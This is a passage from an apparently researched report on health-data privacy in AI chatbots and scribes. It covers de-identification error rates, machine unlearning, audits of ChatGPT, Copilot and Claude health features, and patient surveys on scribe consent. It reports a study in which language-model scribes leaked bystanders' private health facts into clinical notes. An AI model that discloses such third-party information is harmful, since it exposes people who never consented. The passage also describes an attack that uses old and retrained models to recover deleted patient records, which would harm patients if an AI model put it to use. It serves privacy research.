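Some of the most careful recent tests concern names, dates and other identifiers in hospital notes, which are easier to define than sensitive topics. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined fixed patterns, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model on a single workstation, so that no text had to leave the site. On intensive-care nursing notes, the most cautious version missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but only about 54% of the passages it flagged contained one. A version designed for precision raised that figure to 83% and found 96.5% of the identifiers.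 When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) tested general-purpose models on notes about children with cancer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the identifiers at 88% precision, while an older tool, Stanford TiDE, found 76%. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98% but wrongly flagged 2,264 passages, compared with 679 for Sonnet. The reference labels omitted some identifiers, so these percentages are approximate.

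A small error rate still matters when a company shares a lot of text. If it shared 10,000 conversations with one identifier in each, a system that missed 1% of the identifiers would expose 100 people.

Error rates for sensitive topics vary more. In 2025, *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* described a model trained to detect drug use in hospital discharge summaries. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.95 for most individual substances but 0.815 for misuse of prescription opioids, where the drug's name alone doesn't show whether it was misused. Mental health is probably closer to opioid misuse in difficulty, since people often describe distress without naming a condition. None of these figures comes from chatbot conversations, which also contain misspelt drug names and passing remarks about relatives.

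The correct label can depend on context. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, have designed a test with 300 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "I have tested positive" and "My mother has tested positive," but have not yet reported error rates. In their earlier experiments, models sometimes gave the highest sensitivity grade to a sexually transmitted infection that the patient turned out not to have, and missed some positive results.

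Yan and Liu's scheme gives a low grade to a disease that a doctor has ruled out. This makes sense for recording who has the disease, but it protects privacy less well, because people may not want an employer to know that they had reason to take an HIV test. Similarly, if software read "I stopped taking sertraline" in the woman's message as "does not take sertraline" and removed the label, it would expose the history she wanted to protect.

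The privacy of relatives and other people a patient mentions is a further problem, especially with AI scribes. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026) added private facts about other people, such as a friend's anxiety or a boss's politics, to transcripts of ten simulated medical visits. None of these facts mattered to the patient's care. Six language models then wrote notes from the resulting 420 transcripts. When the models had no privacy instruction, between 7% and 36% of the notes included the private information, depending on the model and note format. Facts about other people's health and habits were the most likely to appear.

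Telling the models to include only what was relevant to the patient's care lowered the range to between 2% and 33%. When the models wrote the note first and then edited it to the same standard, every model leaked information in 6% of notes or fewer. But when Chim and colleagues asked the models to edit the note "to preserve privacy", without explaining what that meant, the rate was between 12% and 33%. One note named a colleague and mentioned her mental health issues to state that they "are not included in the clinical note".

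The models date from late 2024, so current scribes may do better. Chim and colleagues also detected the leaks with software that they estimate found about 84% of them. Their rule would still leave the sister's bipolar disorder in the woman's note, because a family history of the illness is relevant to her treatment. A company that wanted to reuse the note for research would need a second filter to remove the diagnosis.

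A story can still be recognisable after every name is removed. *Anonpsy* (2026) presents a system that rewrites psychiatric case histories to disguise the patient. In one of the two cases the paper describes in detail, psychiatrists reported that the rewritten version still brought the original patient to mind. They already knew the case, so this doesn't show that a stranger could identify anyone. But the people most likely to recognise the woman's message, such as her sister or a colleague, also know her.

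Any fixed list of topics will also miss some sensitive information. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* gives the example of a blood type, which is usually harmless but can reveal that a man is not a child's biological father. A labelling system would need information about the family to treat that blood type as sensitive.

A service that filters topics out of free text can truthfully promise only to try, and it can publish how often the filter fails on a sample of its own chats. It can make a much firmer promise about whole conversations, because if a user refuses to let the company share a chat for research, the software only has to check one setting and doesn't have to interpret the text. If the user wants to share part of the chat, the service could show them the redacted text before sending it, though checking it would take them time.

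### Deleting chats, memories and training data

Deleting a chat removes the stored text of the conversation if the company also clears its backups and logs. A memory such as "the user is pregnant" is a separate record, and it can outlast the chat it came from unless the software links the two and deletes both. Chats and memories are ordinary stored data, so an engineer can check whether they have been deleted. The company can promise to delete them by a stated date, except where a court orders it to keep them.

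A trained model contains no such record, because training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each text, and no single number corresponds to the woman's message. Yet models can memorise some passages well enough to repeat them. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found 128 pieces of potentially sensitive information in text that a medical model reproduced, including diagnoses and family relationships. Manual review found 30 identifiers that automatic de-identification had missed.

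Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of such data. As *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the traditional goal is a model that behaves just like one that a company has retrained without the data. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, and A the training procedure. The original model is then A(D), and the model to compare it with is A(D∖F), trained on everything except F. Because training involves chance, running it twice gives slightly different models, so the definition compares probabilities. An unlearning method U is exact if, for every set S of possible models:

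P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = P[A(D∖F) ∈ S]

An approximate method is only meant to bring the two sides close together. In one strict version, each side can be at most e^ε times the other plus δ, where ε and δ are small numbers the company chooses in advance. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

This definition doesn't require removing general medical knowledge from the model. A model retrained without the sertraline message would still have learned from other texts that sertraline treats depression, so it could infer the woman's condition the next time she mentioned the drug.

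The most direct exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted data, but according to the survey, this is generally infeasible for large language models because of the amount of training data. An option that requires less computation is to split the data into, say, 20 parts and train a separate component on each. To remove the influence of one message, the company retrains only the component trained on it.

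Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. One of them, gradient difference, trains the model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget (F) while staying good at predicting the data the company keeps (R). It minimises −L(F) + L(R), where L is the prediction error. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that approximate methods have no formal guarantees, so researchers have to judge them by experiment.

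The results on medical text are poor. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3-8B, on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published reports and on questions about them. They then tried four approximate methods to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients, chosen at random. Two methods kept the model useful but made it forget very little. A third made it forget by reducing its answers to repeated words. The fourth, gradient difference, did the same once it had to forget 20% of the patients. At 5%, the model still worked, but its answers contained about as many of the forgotten patients' disease terms as they did with the first two methods.

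Davoudi and colleagues also tested the model on questions it had not seen in training. Its performance on these was about the same before and after unlearning with the two methods that kept it useful. A company that tested only the original questions might wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

When the patients to be forgotten all had the same disease, those two methods made the model forget more, but also made it worse at answering questions about other patients. As the cancer patients to be forgotten rose from 5% to 25% of the dataset, the model's score on questions about the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37. If many pregnant users withdrew at once, a similar method might make a chatbot worse at answering questions about pregnancy.

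These experiments involved one small model, and three of the four methods changed only a single layer of it. Even the smallest test removed 441 patients at once, so it can't show how well the methods would remove one person's message. Newer methods may do better. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii and Plant (2026) propose one that weakens the statistical link between the text to be forgotten and the internal signals the model uses to predict it. They tested it on personal information, among other material, and showed that it can run on models with 70 billion parameters. But they warn that artificial examples planted in training data can remain detectable after unlearning, which raises doubts about whether current methods remove what a model has memorised.

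Exact unlearning can also expose removed records if somebody has kept the old model. Wu and colleagues trained a model on synthetic patient records and then retrained it without some of them. They assumed that an attacker knew a few details about a patient, such as her name and date of birth, and wanted the rest of her record. The attacker recovered none of the removed records word for word from the retrained model alone, 14% from the old model alone, and 21% by using both.

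The attack works because the two models differ mainly in what the company removed. For each possible next word, the attacker calculates a score:

log q = log p(new) + w × [log p(old) − log p(new)]

Here p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities that the two models give to that word. If w is 1, the score reproduces the old model. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two models, which favours words from the removed records.

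This attack requires a saved copy of the old model or of the probabilities it produced. Anyone can save a copy of a model that its developer has released for download, and retraining later can't remove the data from those copies. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can delete the old version and avoid giving outsiders detailed probabilities.

If a company has already trained on the woman's message, it can truthfully promise to keep the message out of future training, including the next model it builds from scratch, and to tell her when it will retire the models that learned from it. On present evidence, it can't promise that an approximate method has erased the message from those models. It could avoid the problem for many users by waiting, say, 90 days before training on any conversation, because anyone who changed their mind in that time would need only an ordinary deletion.

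## What AI health products offer: audits of policies and settings

A company's decision to delay training on conversations, or never to train on them, can inform a user's consent only if the company tells her about it. Researchers audit such promises by reading privacy policies and help pages and by trying out the products. These audits can establish what a company promises and which choices appear on the screen, but not what happens to a user's message about sertraline on the company's servers or whether she understood the choices.

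### Christakis's audits of chatbots and health products

Christakis compared how five general chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) handle conversations, using material he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. Besides privacy policies and terms of use, he read help pages, company announcements, and the warnings and settings inside the products, because privacy policies often omitted the most important details. Where a company's statements were unclear or inconsistent, he reported that as a finding rather than guessing.

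All five companies trained on consumers' chats by default, and a Stanford study cited by Christakis found the same of six American developers. Users could opt out, but some companies tied that choice to another one. At one service, users had to accept wider reuse of their data to keep continuity between chats. At another, agreeing to training also extended storage from 30 days to five years, although users could still delete chats themselves. A woman who thought she was only helping to improve a model would also have agreed to let the company store a message about her pregnancy for five years.

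All five companies also reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the chat window. All five promised in some form not to sell users' data. Christakis accepts these promises as genuine, but found that users usually couldn't tell which outside contractors might see their chats.

His second audit, *The health AI agent rush*, covered the five products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity that connect to health records, using public material available on 22 March. He compared them on sixteen points, including the six protections that make up his proposed Sealed Mode, and none of the products had all six. None used encryption that would prevent the company itself from reading the data. No company said how long it stored health data, although Perplexity said it looked up raw records when needed and didn't store them permanently.

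Christakis writes in his summary that all five products isolate health data and promise not to train on it, but his detailed comparison only partly supports this. Claude had no separate health area, and Christakis found no documentation of a separate health memory. He couldn't tell whether Amazon had one. Amazon also said that if several patients asked about a drug interaction, it might use the pattern, without their names, to improve later answers.

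The best consent screen he describes was ChatGPT Health's. When people first opened the service, they saw equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons. This made refusing as easy as accepting, but people still had to accept or decline the service as a whole.

Christakis mainly criticizes the companies for attaching their privacy protections to products for connecting medical records, when most people type their symptoms into an ordinary chat. He argues that the companies could have offered the protections on their own, including in Europe, where none of the five products was available. This criticism was only partly fair to ChatGPT Health in January, because people with access could use its protected space without connecting anything. It became much stronger after OpenAI redesigned the product in July.

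### Twelve health chatbot apps

In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited smaller products. They searched Apple's and Google's American app stores for three phrases, including "healthcare chatbot", and looked at the first 20 results for each. Eleven apps met their criteria, which included being available in both stores and having at least 5,000 downloads on Google's. They added a health chatbot that runs inside ChatGPT. The twelve products included symptom checkers, therapy chatbots and a tool for analysing skin conditions.

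The researchers created a test account for each app, asked it common health questions and explored it for at least 20 minutes. They used three checklists, covering sign-up, use of the app and the privacy policy. The results, converted here from percentages to numbers of apps, were:

- Six showed a privacy policy during sign-up.
- Two let people refuse data sharing during sign-up.
- Seven offered a way to limit or turn off data collection during use.
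- Eight let people view the health records they had entered, and three let them download their health information.
- Eleven explained why they collected data, but only five stated how long they kept it.
- None explained what would happen after a data breach.

Most of these apps therefore gave users something close to an all-or-nothing choice at sign-up. Those with finer controls usually offered them later, when users might already have described their symptoms. The mental health apps asked for more detail than the general health apps, but their privacy controls were not noticeably better.

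With twelve apps, a single app changes a result by about eight percentage points. Apps also count equally whether they have about 5,000 downloads or more than 10 million, so the results don't show what the typical user sees. Two researchers tested the checklists on the same app and reached moderate to substantial agreement, then assessed the others separately. Another assessor might have judged some items differently, such as whether a policy was easy to follow.

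### Clue, Ash and Apple's rule on third-party AI

Two other apps offer somewhat finer choices. Clue, a period-tracking app, asks for permission to process data with AI separately from its other requests. If the user declines, the app hides the AI feature but still lets her track her periods.

Whether it is fair to hide the feature from users who refuse permission depends on what the permission covers. An AI feature can't analyse a user's cycle without processing her data, so the company couldn't give her the analysis if she refused. If the same permission also covered training, she would have to let the company train AI on her data to get the analysis, which would be a smaller version of the bundling problem.

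Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, began naming the companies that supply its language models after Apple changed its rules for developers in November 2025. Apple now requires apps in its store to disclose clearly when they share personal data with third parties, expressly including third-party AI, and to get the user's explicit permission first. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rule prompted Ash's disclosure.

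If the woman sent her sertraline message to an app like Ash, she could find out which other companies might receive it, which would be an improvement on a policy that mentions only "service providers". But a list of suppliers doesn't let her refuse one company and accept another, and if the app can't reply without those companies, refusing permission means not using the app.

Apple's rule also applies only to apps in its store, so it doesn't cover the same service on a website or an Android phone. The part about third-party AI adds little when a company such as OpenAI runs its own model, because the company can answer a message without sending it to another AI company.

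### ChatGPT's changes in 2026

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, it kept health chats, files and memories in a separate space. ChatGPT could use a user's other chats to answer a health question, but it never used information from the health space in her other chats. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* also explains that outside apps were off by default. Someone who had already connected an app such as Instacart to ChatGPT had to give the app permission again before it could work with her health chats. This permission was granular because consent for shopping didn't carry over to health.

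The July release removed the separation, so ChatGPT could draw on connected records in any conversation, for example to take an allergy into account when suggesting a restaurant. OpenAI said it made the change because most health conversations were already happening outside the health space. Unless the user turned memory off or used a temporary chat, the new version created memories from health conversations, and these memories could influence later chats on other subjects.

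In return, ChatGPT now asked by default before each use of connected records, and the user could allow it once or always. OpenAI also kept its January promise not to use health information for training or advertisements, but the July version applied to connected records and the conversations that used them, whatever the user's general settings, rather than to everything in the health space.

Under the new terms, OpenAI promised not to train on the woman's conversation if she connected her prescriptions and the chatbot used them to answer her. If she typed the same message without connecting anything, her ordinary training setting applied, so she could get the stronger promise only by giving OpenAI more health data.

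By late November, OpenAI had weakened both the permission prompt and the training promise. Its help page lists the default permission as "Allow low-risk actions". The other options are "Always ask", "Allow read actions" and "Allow all actions". The default appears to be looser than "Allow read actions", so it probably lets ChatGPT read a user's prescriptions without asking her. Conversations that refer to connected records now follow the account's training setting. Christakis found that ChatGPT trained on chats by default, so a user who never opened her settings has probably lost the protection she had in July.

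OpenAI also narrowed its promise about advertising. In its November notice, it rules out using the synced records to target advertisements, but no longer mentions the conversations that use those records. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in the United States in February. According to Christakis, it personalised them by default and, for users with memory on, drew on past chats and stored memories. OpenAI says it doesn't place advertisements in chats about health. That rule only controls where advertisements appear, so on its own it wouldn't stop a memory of the woman's pregnancy from affecting which ones she sees in a chat about holidays. OpenAI may prevent this in some other way, but it doesn't promise to in the health notice.

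The woman could restore much of what she has lost by choosing "Always ask" for her health records, turning off "Improve the model for everyone", and creating a separate project whose memories stay inside it. Each step is simple, but the controls are in three places, and she would first have to learn that the defaults had changed.

### Comparing ChatGPT with Copilot and Claude

The table compares Health in ChatGPT with Microsoft's Copilot Health and Anthropic's Claude. The Copilot Health entries come from Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* as of June 2026. Most of the Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, which took effect in January 2026. Further details about training and memory come from two press reports on the launch of Claude's health connections, Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* and Help Net Security's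 *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight*.

| | Health in ChatGPT | Copilot Health | Claude with health connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission to connect records** | Separate for each source | Separate for each source | Separate for each connection |
| **Training** | Never on synced records; on chats about them, depends on account setting | None | None on connected data; aggregated health data may improve services |
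| **Memory** | Health chats can create memories for use in other chats; user can turn memory off | Separate health profile; user can edit it, delete it or turn memory off | Health chats stay out of memory, according to Neowin |
| **Human review** | Possible; no separate switch described | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the health policy |
| **Sharing** | Vendors, authorities, parties to a business deal, and services the user chooses | No sale to insurers, employers or advertisers; no sharing of chats with ordinary Copilot | Services the user connects, and recipients listed in the general privacy policy |
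| **After disconnecting** | No new data; details in past chats remain | No new data; details in past chats remain | User can revoke access; effect on past chats not stated |
| **Time to deletion** | Synced data within 30 days of disconnecting; chats stay until the user deletes them | Connected records not stored; chats kept 18 months by default | Not stated in the health policy |

Copilot Health offers the clearest protection for what people type. Microsoft promises not to train on anything users share in its health space, whether or not they connect records, and keeps health chats separate from ordinary Copilot. The health profile stores details users ask it to save. When people first open the product, they can allow a one-time search of their earlier Copilot chats for health information, then choose what, if anything, to add to the profile.

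But the protection applies only in Copilot Health. Microsoft advises users of ordinary Copilot not to provide sensitive information, including their health status, if they don't want the company to use it for the purposes in its privacy statement. Many people ask ordinary Copilot about their health anyway. Copilot Health was open only to adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the United States, so most people couldn't use it.

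Microsoft's page also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. In March, Christakis found no storage period for Copilot Health and no public statement about advertising. By June, Microsoft had published a default storage period of 18 months and ruled out using health data for advertising. It still hadn't said whether its staff or contractors could read the chats.

The two press reports on Claude describe Anthropic's training promise differently. Neowin reports that health-related conversations stay out of training, while Help Net Security reports a narrower promise that covers data Claude receives through the connections. The difference matters because OpenAI's November terms protect connected data but not necessarily conversations about it. Anthropic separately says that users can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. That setting is therefore a surer way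 to keep a message out of training than relying on the health promise.

Claude's access to records is more granular. HLTH (2026) reports that people who connect their records through HealthEx can control access by category, from immunisations to clinical notes, and that Claude retrieves only the parts it needs to answer a question. Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists separate tools for fetching medicines, lab results, allergies and other categories. However, Anthropic warns that it can't verify that outside connectors will work as intended or stay the same, so these limits depend partly on another company.

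Apple provides similar controls for data on an iPhone. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* explains that users can choose which types of data each outside app may read, and can change these choices at any time. For example, a user could let ChatGPT read her sleep data but not her menstrual cycle data. Apple requires the app to explain why it is requesting the data, but this permission only controls whether the app can read the data. Once ChatGPT has read her sleep data, OpenAI's settings determine what else the company may do with it.

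### What the off switches do

Most of these products let people revoke a connection or turn off memory, but similar controls have different effects. In the Google Health app, people can separately turn off seven features, including the AI coach, personalised AI insights and the syncing of medical records. When they turn a feature off, Google keeps the data it has already stored. To remove that data, they must open another menu, where they can delete one type of data for today, for a range of dates, or entirely. People can therefore stop using a feature without losing their history, but anyone who assumes that turning it off also deletes the data will be mistaken.

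In Copilot Health, by contrast, the "Delete my health data" button both erases the user's chats, health profile and connections and withdraws their consent to further collection and processing. Microsoft doesn't describe a way to withdraw that overall consent and keep the chats, so a user who wanted to keep an explanation of their medicine would have to copy it elsewhere first. Users can still disconnect individual sources or delete individual chats.

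Samsung Health's original notice asking to use customers' data for AI development was ambiguous enough that people feared refusing would erase years of health records. Digital Trends' *Refusing Samsung Health AI training will not wipe your health history* reports that Samsung then clarified that withdrawing permission removes only the data it collected for AI training, which it stores separately. According to Samsung, the choice had always been granular, but users who feared losing their records would have felt unable to refuse.

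None of the three products in the table lets users set an expiry date for a permission, so the woman couldn't let the chatbot remember her pregnancy only until June. In ChatGPT she would have to delete the memory herself or tell the chatbot that something had changed. Her health profile there has lists for conditions, medicines and family history, and she could ask ChatGPT during a chat to update them to show that she has stopped sertraline. She could also add her sister's bipolar disorder to the family history, although OpenAI intends the connected service for a person's own records and recommends a separate account or project for somebody else's.

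### Uses that people can't refuse

The main secondary uses of health data that users still can't refuse without giving up the service are human review, processing by outside vendors and some kinds of product improvement. Anthropic's health policy allows it to use health data in aggregated form to develop, test and improve its services, and doesn't describe a way to refuse. OpenAI's notice doesn't describe a way to refuse processing by its outside vendors. Google says that people may review conversations with its health coach to improve the feature and fix problems.

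Some review has to be compulsory. If users could switch off checks for abuse, the people those checks are meant to catch would do so, and no setting can override a valid court order. The case for compulsory review is much weaker when its purpose is to improve the product. Christakis recommends that companies provide separate controls for safety checks, analytics and training. The woman could then accept that someone might read her message in an emergency but refuse to let a contractor grade the reply.

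Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a lawsuit about this gap between settings and practice. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI discloses that it may review content, but its policy alone can't establish how many chats people review or what the reviewers see. Finding out would require internal records, testimony or an independent inspection of OpenAI's systems.

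Users also can't reject new terms and keep using the service under the old ones. OpenAI says it may email or notify users if it makes material changes to its health notice, but it doesn't promise to. A user who connected her records in July because OpenAI had ruled out training on the resulting chats would have to notice the November terms and change her settings.

OpenAI could have kept the July terms for existing users until they accepted new ones. It did something similar for people who tested the January version. Their old health chats remain in a separate project, and memories from that project still can't enter their other conversations.

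## What patients say they want: surveys, interviews and clinic observation

Companies chose the controls in these products, and patients might have chosen different ones. Most research asking patients what they want has been about AI scribes and medical records. The scribe studies are the most relevant to the woman's sertraline message, because scribes record people talking about their health. But a patient's answer about a scribe partly reflects how she feels about her doctor, so it may not apply to a chatbot.

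### Two descriptions of the same scribe

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports on an early trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone, a large academic health system in New York. Between March and December 2024, the researchers asked 34 clinicians in the trial for permission to sit in on visits, and 18 agreed. The researchers watched these clinicians introduce the scribe and ask patients for verbal consent, then interviewed the clinicians straight afterwards. To protect patients' privacy, they used a commercial research app to survey a separate group of 103 NYU Langone patients who said a clinician had used a scribe in one of their visits. Each patient received $30 for completing a 60-minute survey, with questions about those visits and hypothetical ones.

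About three-quarters of the patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but their consent depended heavily on how much they knew. After a brief description of the tool, 84 of the 103 (81.6%) consented. After a longer one that detailed its AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, only 57 (55.3%) did. So at least 27 of the 84 who first agreed, about a third, refused once they knew more. On Beauchamp and Faden's account of consent as authorization, a clinic that used the brief description would have had these patients' agreement but not their informed consent.

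The comparison can't show which detail changed patients' minds, because the longer description added several at once. Patients might have objected to the company, the storage, the AI features or some combination. The description's length alone might have made the scribe seem riskier. And because the same people answered both times, the second question could have made them suspect that the first description had left out something worrying. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to versions that change one detail at a time.

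Other answers suggest that the vendor's involvement mattered to patients. Sixty-one patients (59.2%) did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data. Fifty-seven had accepted the scribe after the longer description, so at least 15 accepted it but objected to sharing data with its vendor. A clinic can rarely meet both wishes fully, because the vendor's software usually writes the note, but it could forbid the vendor to keep the recording or use it to develop products.

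Patients were also more comfortable with some uses of the scribe than others. While 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing a routine note, 42.7% were comfortable with it helping to plan treatment and 30.1% with it helping to diagnose them. Nearly all patients said that how the clinic used the audio, where the audio went and who could hear it were important to their decision.

Many of the clinicians couldn't have answered those questions because they were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. One doctor was uncomfortable because he or she had heard that the product team would keep the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. Others saw that patients might feel unable to refuse, and one asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some complained that explaining the scribe used up time they needed for the visit.

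Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients about the scribe before the visit and confirming their consent in the room. They would keep this consent separate from the general treatment consent form. Some of the clinicians wanted to leave informing patients and getting consent to the registration desk. That would save them time and might put less pressure on patients, but one doctor pointed out that people often agree to forms without reading them.

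### Larger surveys in California

Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues surveyed primary care patients at the University of California, Davis before its clinics introduced AI scribes (*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, 2025). They emailed 9,171 people in early 2024, and 1,893 completed the survey. Of these, 48% thought a scribe would have a good effect on their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% thought the effect would be bad.

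The survey described a device like a mobile phone that listens to the conversation and writes notes for the doctor to check. This was closer to NYU's brief description than to the longer one, because it left out who would store the recording and whether a company would receive it. The results are therefore better evidence of what patients think about automatic note-taking than of which uses of the audio they would allow. Of the 1,330 comments describing their concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about the recording itself.

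When asked about the best time to hear about the scribe, 43% of patients at Davis chose booking and 32% chose arrival in the examination room. Patients told when they book the appointment have days to look up the vendor or think of questions, which they can't do while the doctor waits to start.

*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Stanford patients after visits in which a doctor had used an AI scribe. Of the 2,202 who replied, 73.6% wanted the doctor to use it again and 18.9% did not. Stanford required clinicians to tell patients about the recording, and patients could decline. If clinicians followed that rule, the 416 patients who didn't want a scribe next time had all gone along with it once. The survey didn't ask about privacy or the reasons for patients' answers, so they may have disliked something other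 than the use of their data. Only patients whose visits had been recorded received these questions, so the results leave out those who had refused the scribe.

Few patients seem to refuse when a clinic asks. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in which fewer than 0.5% refused when clinics used standard signs or spoken explanations. Patterson, Kovacs and Lees's *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) describes a small palliative care trial in which two trainee doctors obtained consent in all 21 cases where they used the scribe.

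Patients may mind less in practice than in a survey, but someone who has seen a poster, or heard a sentence or two from a doctor who is ready to begin, probably knows no more than NYU's patients did after the brief description. A refusal rate also includes patients who never noticed the sign among those who didn't object. In the suit against Sharp HealthCare, the patient alleges that nobody asked him, and a clinic that counted only refusals would have found nothing wrong with his visit.

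### Consent during the visit

A patient who has agreed to a scribe may change her mind once the conversation turns to something private. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in and around Toronto who had used scribes. They followed five through their clinics, had the other twelve demonstrate how they worked, and interviewed all 17.

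One doctor described a patient who consented to the scribe and later asked for it to be turned off, and said this usually happened when people were already vulnerable and stressed. Another patient didn't want a sensitive matter recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion or writing a note about him. A right to erasure would not have helped him much, because he wanted the recording to stop.

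Huang and colleagues conclude that consent to a scribe may work better as "an ongoing negotiation across the encounter" than as a single agreement. They recommend a visible pause control and a clear sign of whether the device is recording. If the woman told her doctor about the sertraline, she could ask for a pause before mentioning her sister, and the doctor could still type the family history. But people often realise only afterwards that they have said something private, so the pause control would also need a way to delete the last minute or two of the recording.

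Repeated consent takes time. Fifteen of the 17 doctors described introducing the scribe and obtaining consent as a burden. One of them, at a rural walk-in clinic, estimated that it took two to five minutes with a new patient. Visits there lasted 10 to 15 minutes, so it could take up half of the shortest visits.

Some doctors neither mentioned nor used the scribe when they expected a sensitive conversation. Clinicians at NYU also relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike it. This spares a distressed patient an awkward question, but the doctor makes the choice for her and may guess wrong. One Toronto doctor found that patients with mental health problems felt more heard when the doctor wasn't typing, so some of them might have wanted the scribe.

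The study is better evidence of how doctors handle consent than of what patients think. Huang and colleagues interviewed no patients, and 14 of the 17 doctors were satisfied with their scribes. The researchers also left the room whenever a patient didn't want observers or the doctor decided not to use the scribe, so they learned about refusals mainly from the doctors.

*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a questionnaire survey of 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Twenty-four wanted the clinic to ask for consent every time it used the AI, and another 12 wanted it to ask at every visit. Six would have consented once for all future visits, and 12 preferred that the clinic not use AI at all.

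These answers don't fit well with the answers to another question on the same form. Only 28 people said they wanted to know if the doctor was using AI, so at least eight of the 36 who chose repeated consent hadn't said they wanted to know, even though a doctor can't ask for consent without telling the patient about the tool. Some people had probably never considered the matter, and only six said they understood this kind of AI very well. The survey gives good reason to doubt that one signature would satisfy most patients, but it isn't enough to set an exact schedule for asking.

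People also disagree about how often researchers should ask for consent. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public* (2026) reports a survey of 1,510 people, most of them already taking part in long-running health studies. In the survey, 41.7% wanted researchers to ask every time they shared the data, 39.0% wanted to consent once, at the start, and 8.9% wanted only to be told about each use. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* (Muller, van Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reports that members of a patient panel in the Netherlands liked being able to change their consent over time. Some wanted close control over each use, and others preferred broad approval with an opt-out or an independent committee.

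This disagreement supports meta consent more clearly than it supports any one schedule. Clinics could offer something similar for scribes, asking patients at every visit if they wanted that, or only once if they preferred, as six people in the fracture clinic did.

### What patients would leave unsaid

Worries about secondary use can damage patients' care if a scribe makes them hold back. Lawrence and colleagues asked people how they would behave with the scribe on. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% said they would talk as usual. But 35.0% said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether mentioning illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

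The woman's sertraline is a mental health matter, so on these figures about one patient in three in her position might hesitate to tell a doctor what she told the chatbot. Her doctor might then treat her as though she were still taking the drug. That risk would be a serious objection to the recording even if the vendor never misused it.

In the fracture clinic, 16 of 54 patients said they would be less open about their concerns, and 24 disagreed. Injuries are a less delicate subject than mental health, although a patient may have to explain how an injury happened. Seven of the Toronto doctors thought patients were holding back or had seen them hesitate, but a doctor can't easily tell what a patient has decided not to mention.

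These are predictions and impressions. Many patients expect to censor themselves, but none of the three studies compared what patients disclosed with and without a scribe, so they don't show how much information doctors lose. Patients also keep some things from doctors who type their own notes. People may also overestimate how careful they would be. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* (2021) describes an experiment that tried to change how much university students thought about privacy, or how far they trusted a study to protect it. Neither attempt had much effect on what they disclosed. But those students had volunteered for online research and saw only subtle cues, whereas a patient knows that a device is recording her voice.

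Lawrence and colleagues suggest that patients could accept a scribe for routine visits and refuse it for mental health assessments. A clinic could apply this granular permission by visit type, without software that interprets speech. It would work well for a scheduled psychiatric appointment, but not for a patient who comes in about a sore knee and mentions near the end that she has stopped her antidepressant. A pause button would be more useful to her.

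### What patients did with thirty choices

The most detailed evidence on granular permissions concerns medical records, not conversations. Lu and colleagues used the iAGREE prototype, which has ten types of data and three kinds of recipient, to study what people thought of controlling how their de-identified records are used in research. They showed a video of the prototype to 16 health system leaders at five academic medical centres. Then, in June 2024, 523 patients tried it online, set their preferences and answered a survey.

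Eighty-five percent of the patients agreed that they would use such a platform if their own healthcare provider offered it, and 84% said it would make them more confident of having a say over their information.

Participants' settings varied with the type of data. Fewer than 40% would share pregnancy information with any of the three kinds of recipient, and only 36% would share general clinical information with government agencies. More than half were willing to share in every other combination of data and recipient, including those involving mental health data. The differences between types of data were statistically significant for all three kinds of recipient, and greatest for government agencies.

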